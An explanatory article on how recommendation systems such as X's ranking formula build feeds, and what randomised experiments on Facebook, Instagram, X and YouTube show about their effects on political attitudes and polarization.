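# How recommendation systems change what people think and do, and whether the changes are harmful or beneficial

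## How recommendation systems choose content, and how their effects are measured

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that selects items for each user from a larger collection and orders them. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Shops such as Amazon and streaming services such as Netflix and Spotify also use recommenders.

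According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, Amazon deployed the first widely known recommendation system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000. Both used collaborative filtering, which suggests what people with similar purchases went on to buy. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s. Twitter, now X, introduced a ranked feed in 2016, and ByteDance launched TikTok the same year with a main feed that depends very little on whom the user follows.

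People disagree about how much recommendation systems change their users and which of the changes are harmful. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users to assess the risks their services create, including how the design of their recommendation systems contributes to those risks. To judge the evidence, readers need to know what the software does and what researchers compared it with when they measured its effects.

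### From the stock of posts to the feed

A platform builds a feed in four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. During moderation, it removes items that break its rules, such as spam or gore. Up to billions of items may remain, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), and candidate generation narrows them to a set small enough to analyze more closely. Speed matters more than accuracy at this stage. A common technique represents each user and each post as a long list of numbers, treats the numbers as coordinates, and retrieves the posts near the user.

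X is the most detailed public example because the company has released much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 version of the code and found that the system gathered about 1,700 candidate posts each time a user opened the main feed. Some came from accounts the user followed, and the rest came from other accounts through about 35 separate sources.

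Ranking gives each candidate a score for the individual user. A machine-learning model predicts engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Put simply, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, the model bases its prediction on how similar users responded to similar posts. The prediction depends mostly on past behaviour. By the essay's rough estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos watched or skipped. With that much data, knowing the person's age adds little.

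Platforms choose engagement as the target because every post on the screen produces feedback within seconds, whereas a company can't easily trace a user's satisfaction next year to one post today. Services measure engagement differently. YouTube ranks by expected watch time, and Facebook in 2018 adopted a weighted mix of likes, reactions, comments and reshares. Writers for Lawfare, several of whom work at Instagram, say that platforms also consider how recent a post is and how users answer surveys.

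Re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole. Ranking by score alone could fill the screen with one prolific author, so X lowers the score of each further post by the same person. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog article based on an AI-assisted reading of X's 2026 code, reports that an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and no post falls below 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. Another step penalises posts that are too similar to one another.

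The stages overlap in practice. X selects 50 posts but shows 35, because it checks posts against its content rules again after ranking and wants spares to replace any that fail. Advertisements go in last and can change the order again.

### Scoring two posts

In August 2026 X published the weights that turn predictions into a score, as a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes. The full sum has about sixty terms. Five are enough to show how it works:

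score = 0.5 × P(like) + 5 × P(comment) + 5 × P(share) + 0.004 × (expected seconds of dwell time) − 43.2 × P("not interested")

P is the predicted probability that this user will take the action, and dwell time is how long the user will look at the post. The numbers are from X and date from August. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the numbers for likes, replies and shares by private message, and gives a much higher number, 20, for copying a post's link. The next example uses invented predictions for one user about a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's political argument.

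| Term | Weight | Friend's photo | Stranger's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% → 0.100 | 5% → 0.025 |
| Comment | 5 | 2% → 0.100 | 6% → 0.300 |
| Share | 5 | 1% → 0.050 | 2% → 0.100 |
| Dwell time | 0.004 per second | 6 s → 0.024 | 20 s → 0.080 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.2% → −0.086 | 0.4% → −0.173 |
| Score | | 0.188 | 0.332 |

The argument ranks higher than the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. It still ranks higher after the discount for strangers' posts, with a score of 0.249. But if the predicted chance that the user taps "not interested" on the argument were 0.8% instead of 0.4%, it would score 0.159 and rank below the photo even without the discount.

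As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the formula multiplies each weight by the chance that this viewer will take the action, and ignores how many people already have. The weight for reporting a post was −234, and after the release a story spread that one report cancels 468 likes. That story mistakes the weights for exchange rates. Rare actions need large weights to make any difference to the total.

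Companies also choose the weights, and they revise them often. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that the file with the 2023 weights had changed once in the short time since its release. Under those early weights, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like; by August 2026, it counted ten times as much. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release, reports that by early December the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the "not interested" penalty to 55.72. Any measured effect of "the algorithm" is therefore an effect of the settings in use at the time.

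Published code is also limited as evidence. In the 2025 release that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 ranking weights were set to a default of zero, the real values were stored elsewhere, and the model that made the predictions was missing. The 2026 release filled many of these gaps, but outsiders still cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

### What may change in a user

The claim that an algorithm "changes people" can refer to at least seven things, and researchers record them in different ways.

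| What may change | Meaning | How researchers usually record it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Which items reach the person's screen | Feed logs, screen captures |
| Behaviour | What the person does: clicks, replies, buys, votes | Platform logs, purchase data, surveys |
| Habit | How far use today raises use later | Use in the weeks after an experiment ends |
| Belief | What the person takes to be true or right in public affairs | Survey questions |
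| Attention | What the person notices, and how long they can stay with one thing | Timed tasks, self-reports |
| Taste | What the person enjoys | Ratings, choices made outside the feed |
| Reflective values | What the person cares about on reflection, including which desires they would like to have | Interviews, considered answers |

A recommendation system may change a person's exposure, behaviour, habits, beliefs, concentration, tastes or values, and a change in one need not bring a change in the next. Suppose a video app starts showing a man clips of road cycling. His exposure has changed even if he swipes past every clip. If he watches them for the three weeks of the Tour de France and then stops, his behaviour has changed but he hasn't formed a habit. He might start opening the app at breakfast every day without changing his beliefs about doping in the sport. If a clip persuades him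 that doping is common, he may still read a book for as long at a stretch as he did before. His concentration could suffer, with his mind drifting to the app at work, even though he enjoys cycling no more than last year. He could also acquire a taste for footage of crashes and wish he hadn't, because he still thinks it wrong to take pleasure in other people's injuries.

Nor do the changes have to arrive in that order. A headline can alter the belief of somebody who never clicks on it.

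Platforms automatically log what users are shown and much of what they do. To measure anything else, researchers have to ask people, test them or watch what they do elsewhere, which costs more and produces noisier data. A study of clicks on partisan posts therefore can't show whether the users became more partisan; researchers have to measure that separately.

### The baseline

An algorithm's effect is the average outcome with the algorithm minus the average outcome under some alternative, called the baseline. Without a baseline, the effect has no definite size and may not have a definite sign.

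In an invented example, researchers give four groups of similar people a 20-question current-affairs quiz after a month. The group with the personalised feed averages 11 correct answers.

| Baseline | Average score under the baseline | Effect of the personalised feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 12 | −1 |
| Random feed | 9 | +2 |
| No platform | 11 | 0 |

All three measured effects are correct, because each compares the algorithm with a different alternative. People in the chronological group follow a couple of newspapers, and they see more headlines when the newest posts come first. The random feed draws on everything on the platform, most of which has nothing to do with the news in their country. People who left the platform watched television news in the time they gained. A critic could truthfully say that the algorithm leaves people less informed than a chronological feed or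 leaving the platform would, while the company could truthfully say that it leaves them better informed than a random feed would.

The chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, has biases of its own, although researchers often treat it as the natural baseline. Accounts that post all day take up most of it. Earlier recommendations also affect what it shows. X, for example, places a panel of suggested accounts at the sixth position in its main feed, and users who follow one of them then get its posts in their chronological feed. Switching from the personalised feed to the chronological one changes the order of posts and also removes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

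The no-platform baseline is even broader, because it removes friends, messages and advertisements along with the ranking, and frees the time people spend on them. This comparison suits someone deciding whether to delete an app, but is of little use to an engineer deciding whether to change a weight in the ranking algorithm. In their own tests, companies mostly compare a new version of an algorithm with the previous one, which cannot reveal a harm that both versions share.

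### Research designs

Much early evidence came from observational studies, in which researchers looked for patterns in records of what people saw and did. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) notes that such studies can support conclusions about a whole population when the dataset is large and representative, but warns of confounding variables. For example, people who watch a lot of partisan video may have been partisans before they opened the app. Controlled studies deal with this by comparing people who get a recommender with similar people who don't. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) distinguishes this approach from observing people under a single system. The most reliable kind of controlled study is the randomised controlled trial. As *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes it, researchers assign participants by chance to a treatment or control group, so that the groups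 differ on average only in what the researchers gave them.

Platforms are in the best position to run such trials. Their engineers can change a single weight for some accounts, keep everything else the same, and compare the logs of very large groups of users, who notice nothing. X's 2026 code includes a built-in tool for this, which assigns every pairing of a post and a viewer to one of 100 fixed groups so that the company can withhold a chosen share of posts, set to zero by default. But the company decides which questions to study and which results to publish, and its logs are weak evidence of what users believe or like.

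Users in the two groups read and answer each other, so a change in what one group posts alters the other group's feeds and distorts the comparison. Writers and video makers have no reason to adapt to a change that reaches 1% of their audience, but they might adapt a great deal if it reached everyone.

Outside researchers can measure some of a feed's effects by paying users to switch feeds. They recruit volunteers, randomly assign some of them to the platform's chronological setting, and survey everyone before and after. This isolates the effect of a choice that a real user could make, but it works only if the platform offers an alternative feed. The Digital Services Act requires the largest services to provide at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, though that feed need not be chronological. Participants know which feed they have, which may affect their answers, and some return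 to their old feed. Because participants' friends keep the old feed, the experiment can't show what would happen if the whole platform switched.

Browser extensions give researchers finer control. An extension is a small add-on program that can intercept the feed a platform sends before the user sees it, score the posts by a different rule, and re-order them. Researchers can push down one kind of post, such as angry political ones, while keeping the rest of the experience the same, and they don't need the company's cooperation. But the extension can only work with posts the platform has already chosen to send. It also reaches people who browse on a computer more easily than people who use the phone app, and the two groups may differ.

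In paid abstention studies, researchers pay a random group to deactivate an account for some weeks and compare them with people who keep using theirs. This measures the platform's total effect on a person, relative to whatever that person does instead, but cannot show how much of the effect comes from the ranking. It also cannot show what would happen if everybody left, because the participants' friends are still making plans on the app.

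Audits with automated accounts, often called sock puppets, use no human participants. A script opens new accounts, has them follow certain people or watch certain videos, and records what the recommender offers next. Researchers can make two scripts differ in a single action, which is more control than they could have over people. Such an audit measures exposure, but it can't measure changes in beliefs or tastes because the accounts have none. A script that watches every video to the end may also get a feed that few people see. Bekavac and Mayer add that studies of outputs can show how a system behaves but not why. They suggest combining these studies with access to code and settings, which could show whether a skew comes from the pool of candidates, the weights or a paid boost.

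Researchers can use simulations to study longer periods than any experiment covers. They model users and the recommender, let the two interact for thousands of rounds, and can rerun the same history under a different algorithm. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) states that simulation is useful for studying long-term dynamics that short tests miss, but that modelling choices affect the results. This is a serious weakness when the question is whether people change. If the modeller assumes that users come to like whatever they see often, their simulated tastes will shift toward the feed, and the result restates the assumption. Simulations can show what would follow if people responded in a given way, but only data from people can show whether they do.

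### Intention-to-treat effects and standard deviations

Two statistical terms come up in almost every experiment of this kind, and an invented trial can illustrate both. Researchers recruit 2,000 users of a personalised feed and ask a random 1,000 of them to switch to the chronological one. Afterwards everyone rates the opposing political party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The group asked to switch averages 31.2, and the other group averages 30.0.

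Only 600 of the 1,000 people asked to switch stayed on the chronological feed. They may be more patient or less keen on politics than those who switched back, so comparing only them with the people who never got the request would mix the effect of the feed with the effect of those traits. The intention-to-treat effect instead compares the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not everyone complied. Here, the request to switch increased warmth by 1.2 points, so the effect of the personalised feed is −1.2 points with the group asked to switch as the baseline.

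The 1.2-point figure understates the feed's effect on people who switched. If the request didn't affect people who ignored it, and nobody in the other group switched unasked, the average effect on those who complied is 1.2 divided by the share who complied, or 1.2 / 0.6 = 2 points. A policymaker who plans to offer people a choice will care more about the 1.2 points, because many people would also go back to their old feed under the policy.

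How large a 1.2-point effect is depends on how widely people's ratings differ. Researchers therefore often divide an effect by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the outcome among people, so that they can compare results measured on different scales. If ratings in this trial have a standard deviation of 20 points, the effect is 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle past about 2% of people. The same 1.2 points would look larger in a sample of like-minded people, because their ratings have a smaller standard deviation.

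An average also doesn't show how an effect is distributed. An average warming of 1.2 points could mean that everyone warmed by that amount, or that 3% of people warmed by 40 points and the rest not at all. The difference would matter a lot to anyone worried about a vulnerable minority.

The estimate of 1.2 points is also uncertain because of chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.75 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between −0.6 and 3.0. A trial of this size is too small to distinguish an effect of 1.2 points from zero, and a report that it "found no effect" would mean only that any average effect was probably smaller than about 3 points. Halving the margin would require four times as many participants.

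## Effects on beliefs and political attitudes

The largest experiments on feeds and political beliefs took place on Facebook and Instagram around the November 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with outside academics to change the feeds of consenting users and survey them before and after the vote. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* lists six papers from the project, published between July 2023 and December 2024. Other researchers have since run trials on X without the company's help, and some found effects where the Meta trials had found none.

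### The Meta experiments of 2020

Critics of personalised feeds had often suggested going back to chronological ones. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. They spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer posts with uncivil language or slurs. The switch had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or their affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one.

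In another trial, researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Those users saw far less political news and clicked on partisan news less often. By the end they knew less about current events, but their opinions and their polarization had not measurably changed.

Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested whether echo chambers on Facebook polarize users. They found that most of what Americans saw on Facebook came from sources that shared their politics, although little of it was political. In a trial with 23,377 users, they cut posts from such sources by about a third between late September and late December. The users saw more posts from sources with opposing politics and less uncivil language. This did not measurably change any of the eight preregistered attitude measures, which included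 ideological extremity, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims.

In the project's newest paper, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues showed participants about 70% less content in their feeds from sources that repeatedly published falsehoods, and found no measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes. A source counted as untrustworthy if it had at least two strikes from Meta, based on ratings by outside fact-checkers. According to AdNews' *STUDY: Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026), the average Facebook participant's daily views of these sources fell from 5.6 to 2.6, while the Instagram average fell from 22.9 to 10.6. Both drops are about 54%, smaller than 70% because people also reach such sources outside the feed.

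There was little to remove, because untrustworthy sources supplied only 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. On Facebook, 23% of users accounted for 80% of the exposure. The researchers found no effect among heavy consumers either, but that estimate is less precise. AdNews also reports that most of the exposure came from sources people had chosen to follow, which limits how much of it recommendations could have caused.

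Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, describes the trial's limits in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). On Facebook, the treatment removed about three of the 250 posts a user saw each day. Anything the fact-checkers had missed counted as trustworthy and stayed in the feed, which could have left a great deal of misleading content in place. Rizoiu cites an estimate that, for posts about COVID vaccines, unflagged misleading material had 46 times the total impact of flagged material. The trial is therefore good evidence about removing known repeat offenders but weak evidence about misleading content in general.

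The control groups were also unusual. From around early November 2020, Meta ran 63 emergency measures for all users to slow the spread of misinformation. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) showed that these measures reduced misinformation in ordinary feeds, by an estimated 24% according to UTS. The chronological-feed trial therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that was temporarily showing less misinformation than usual. Nobody can now repeat the misinformation trial in the United States, because Meta ended its fact-checking programme and the associated system of strikes there in April 2025.

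Magdalena Wojcieszak, an academic on the project, explains the null results in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*. She argues that most people take little interest in politics and see little of it, while those who do see misinformation already hold firm views and may look for material that supports them. If she is right, a feed should have more influence on a platform with a lot of political content, and on questions people have not yet decided.

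### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X fits the first of those conditions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) asked about recent events as well as long-held loyalties. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a personalised feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who began, 4,965 finished.

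About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. They measured the effect of switching the algorithm on among 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among 3,759 who started on the personalised feed.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
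|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 points | −1.6 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. (Some differences don't match the percentages exactly because of rounding.) People who switched the algorithm on also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching it on moved a combined index of all the questions on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

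Switching off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, also in a conservative direction. A small sample can't explain this null result, because three times as many people took part in this half of the study as in the other. The reported P value suggests a plausible range of about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes the −0.12 expected from a full reversal.

Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with. The combined measure of the two moved by less than 0.01 standard deviations in both experiments. People could therefore come to think worse of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, without feeling colder towards Democrats.

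These are intention-to-treat effects, so they understate the effect on people who used the feed they were assigned. In the full sample, 85.4% reported using their assigned feed always or most of the time, and Gauthier and colleagues assume that everyone else used the other feed. If that is correct, and compliance was equal in both groups, then 85.4% of the people asked to switch the algorithm on used it, as did 14.6% of those asked to keep the chronological feed. The request therefore changed the feed of 85.4 − 14.6 = 70.8% of people, and the effect on these people's views of Zelensky is 7.4 / 0.708, or about 10.5 percentage points.

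Dividing the original 7.4 points by 0.854 gives 8.7 points, but this is correct only if nobody in the comparison group switched to the algorithmic feed. Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded which feed they were on, and 89% of them complied. Using that rate gives an estimate of about 9.5 points. All these figures are imprecise, since the 95% interval for the original estimate runs from 1.8 to 13.0 points.

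Switching the algorithm on changed opinions, but switching it off did not change them back. The researchers' explanation is that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative political activists. At the end of the study, a chronological feed for these participants would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who has used the personalised feed for years has presumably already followed such accounts, and still follows them after moving to the chronological feed.

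The algorithm also raised the share of conservative posts slightly, from 14.6% of the feed to 17.1%, and cut news organisations' share from 26.7% to 11.3%. People who switched the algorithm off got many of their news posts back but didn't change their minds, which counts against the idea that seeing less news shifted opinions as much as seeing more posts from activists did.

The explanation based on followed accounts has gaps. The researchers randomised which feed people saw but not which accounts they followed, so they could not test the mechanism directly. The share of people following conservative accounts rose by only 3.7 percentage points, although people who already followed some may have followed more. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were also older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry,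 but the two groups may differ in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control over what they see.

The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample is too small to be sure. If this pattern is real, the algorithm strengthened people's existing leanings more than it converted opponents. The result comes from X in 2023, under one owner and one version of the software.

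### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes many things at once. It can bring more political posts and fewer insults, and if those have opposite effects on people, the average effect may be close to zero. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only how much hostile political content people saw.

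In one experiment, a browser extension sent each participant's personalised X feed to a language model, which checked every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Before the treatment began, hostile posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

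The 1,256 participants used X for three days as a baseline and then for seven days with the treatment. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, and those shown more rated it 2.5 degrees colder.

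About three quarters of participants reported no impact on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants' anger and sadness changed in the expected directions in answers given inside the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

The two main results are statistically significant by a narrow margin, with intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and −4.79 to −0.17 for the cooling. Surprisingly, removing nearly all hostile posts and adding a modest number had effects of about the same size, but with intervals this wide, the true effects could differ a lot. The final survey came the day after the treatment ended, so the experiment cannot show whether the change lasted. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. That comparison gives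 a sense of the effect's size, but does not mean that a week with a less hostile feed reverses three years of political change.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In a later, much longer trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X together from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the algorithms came from an open competition among researchers. The team randomly assigned 9,386 people either to one of the five algorithms or to a control group that kept each platform's normal ranking. A browser extension applied the new rankings.

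| Ranking algorithm | What it did | Effect on polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes or come from a surprising source | −0.020 |
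| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | −0.011 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* |
| All five together | | −0.027* |

Asterisks mark results that are significant at the 5% level. The combined effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny, but the researchers also describe it as a fall of 1.5 degrees on the party thermometer, or about as much as polarization usually increases in two and a half years.

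Both descriptions can be accurate because people differ so much in how they rate the parties. The thermometer gap, a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other one, averaged 40 degrees with a standard deviation of 35. Some people feel almost the same about both parties, while others give their own party 95 and the other party 5. A change of 1.5 degrees is therefore only about 0.04 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle past fewer than 2% of other people. The effect is smaller still on the full index, which also includes questions about having friends in each party. But polarization in the United States has risen by only about 0.6 degrees a year, so even a small effect can equal several years of the trend.

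The 1.5-degree change is also less certain than the effect on the index. Its 95% interval runs from about −3.0 to +0.1, so it misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone who wants less hostility in politics would count as progress. The result is only loosely comparable to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier X experiment, though Stray and colleagues call the two similar. The earlier figure is the change in warmth towards the other party, while theirs is the change in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties.

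Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the last survey in January 2025. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, which makes the comparison between groups more credible, but the people who stayed may still not be typical of social media users.

The main estimate also combines the January survey with one from the week before the election. Three of the algorithms did not start on Facebook until 21 October, so some participants had used them on that platform for two weeks or less when they answered the earlier survey. The estimate is therefore an average over different lengths of treatment rather than the effect after six months.

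The team had planned to test ten main outcomes. They found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or scores on a news quiz, even among people who got extra news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

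With so many outcomes, one or two may pass the 5% threshold by chance. The effect on polarization is more likely to be real than most, because the researchers designed four of the five algorithms to reduce it and all five estimates are in the same direction. Participants also had little exposure to the new rankings, because the extension worked only on computers, where they actively used the three sites for about eight and a half minutes a day on average. Their phones kept the normal feeds. A platform that changed its ranking on every device would reach people for much longer each day, though doing so without telling them might count as manipulation.

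### YouTube and "rabbit holes"

People worry that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. This worry combines two claims, one about what the system recommends and another about how the videos affect viewers.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether YouTube's recommendations lead users to more partisan videos. They gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real users. Some accounts then kept watching what the real user had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan on average than those the real users chose, and the difference was largest for users with very partisan histories. The study covers a period after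 YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so it does not show whether the earlier versions, which prompted the concern, made viewing more partisan.

On the second claim, Naijia Liu and colleagues' *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos, and gave people either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant affected what people chose to watch but had little effect on their opinions about policy. Stray and colleagues warn that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to real ones. The experiments also tested only short-term exposure, so they may not show the effects of watching a channel every night for a year.

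*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026) covers a longer period of ordinary use. It found no substantial relation between how much Americans used social media and how well they could tell true claims from false ones. But the study is observational and does not separate recommendations from everything else on the platforms.

This evidence counts against the claim that YouTube's recommendations push the typical viewer towards extremism, but it doesn't rule out that they radicalise a few people. If they radicalised one viewer in a thousand, a sample of 9,000 would include about nine such viewers, who would barely change the average.

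### Why the results differ

The experiments look less contradictory side by side.

| Experiment | Platform and change | Length | Hostility between parties | Other political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram: algorithm off | 3 months | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram: fewer untrustworthy sources | 3 months | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
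| Gauthier and colleagues | X: algorithm off | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X: algorithm on | 7 weeks | No detectable effect | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X: fewer hostile posts | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | Not a main outcome |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X: five new rankings | 6 months | 0.027 standard deviations lower | No effect on support for violence |

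Trials that switched an algorithm off, on Meta's platforms and on X, found no shift in opinions on policy and the news. Only Gauthier and colleagues switched one on for people who had been living without it, and they did find a shift. The Meta results are therefore equally compatible with Facebook's algorithm having had an earlier influence that switching it off does not undo, and with it never having influenced these attitudes. To tell which is right, researchers would need to switch the algorithm on for Facebook users who had avoided it, and few such people exist.

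Results also depend on which outcome is measured. No experiment that switched a whole feed found a change in affective polarization. People have usually held their feelings about the parties for decades, whereas in 2023 many Americans were still forming a view of the investigations into Trump. Measures of polarization can also miss a shift that affects everyone equally. If a feed moved everybody one step to the right, the distance between the parties would stay the same.

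Piccardi and colleagues changed how users felt about the other party within a week. Their extension moved hostile posts lower in the feed, whether or not the user followed the accounts that posted them. Users who switch to a chronological feed still see hostile posts from accounts they follow. This may be why demoting a particular kind of content can change feelings when turning off the whole algorithm doesn't.

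X also has more political content to rank in its feeds. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded there were political, compared with a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, so their result might be much weaker for someone who uses X to follow football.

It's harder to tell whether the effect fades over time. The week-long experiment found a larger effect than the six-month one. This could be because people get used to a changed feed, or because the experiments differed in their platforms, their measures and the posts they changed. Surveying the same people after a week, a month and a year on the same altered feed would be a good test.

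The null results from the Meta trials are good evidence against large short-term effects, but the trials could have missed very small ones. If the 23,377 users in the like-minded sources trial had been divided into two equal groups, with no statistical adjustments, the margin of error would have been about 0.026 standard deviations. An effect as small as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would then have reached statistical significance only about half the time.

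### How ranking changes what people post

In all of these experiments, researchers changed what some users saw while politicians, journalists and video makers went on posting for everybody else. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that the experiments therefore miss a second effect. Ranking gives some messages a bigger audience, the people who post learn which ones reach more people, and the supply of posts gradually changes for all users.

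An experiment that switches some users to a chronological feed would not detect the effect of engagement ranking on what creators post. In an invented example, 10% of a platform's posts are hostile before it adopts engagement ranking. Creators notice that hostile posts reach more people and make more of them, and after a few years 20% of posts are hostile. The ranking also moves these posts up, so they fill 25% of the personalised feed. Researchers then switch some users to a chronological feed, where the share is 20%, and conclude that the algorithm adds 5 percentage points. Compared with a platform that had never used engagement ranking, it has added 15. The experiment doesn't detect the other 10 points because they appear in both groups' feeds.

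There is some evidence for each step. On X in 2023, the median post in the personalised feed had 933 likes, against 40 in the chronological feed, so anyone looking to their personalised feed for tips on what to post would mostly see posts that were already popular. William Brady and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users for *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021) and found that users who got more likes and retweets than usual for an outraged tweet were more likely to express outrage later. According to internal Facebook documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, a Polish political party's social media team estimated that Facebook's 2018 ranking change had caused its share of negative posts to rise from half to 80%.

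Each piece of this evidence has limits. The audience counts show what the algorithm selected, not how creators responded. Brady's team studied rewards from other users, which ranking can increase but does not create. The Polish figure is one party's own estimate, and parties have reason to blame Facebook for their own tone. Politicians attacked each other before feeds existed, so some of the rise in hostility might have happened without them.

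A more serious objection is that posts can only change the beliefs of people they reach, and the experiments already show what happens when exposure changes. Cutting hostile posts by 91% warmed people's feelings by about two degrees. If ranking has doubled the number of hostile posts, the direct effect on a reader over a week or a few months is probably similar. For the supply effect to be much larger, it would have to build up over years or work through something other than the feed. For example, a politician who learns online that insults work might also use them on television and in parliament, where they reach people who have never opened the app. The experiments can't rule out either possibility, but they don't provide evidence for either.

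The same reasoning applies to better algorithms. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform used them for everyone, partly because creators would start writing more constructive posts. Creators might do that, but they might also learn which phrases the classifier scores as compassionate and add them to the start of the same attacks.

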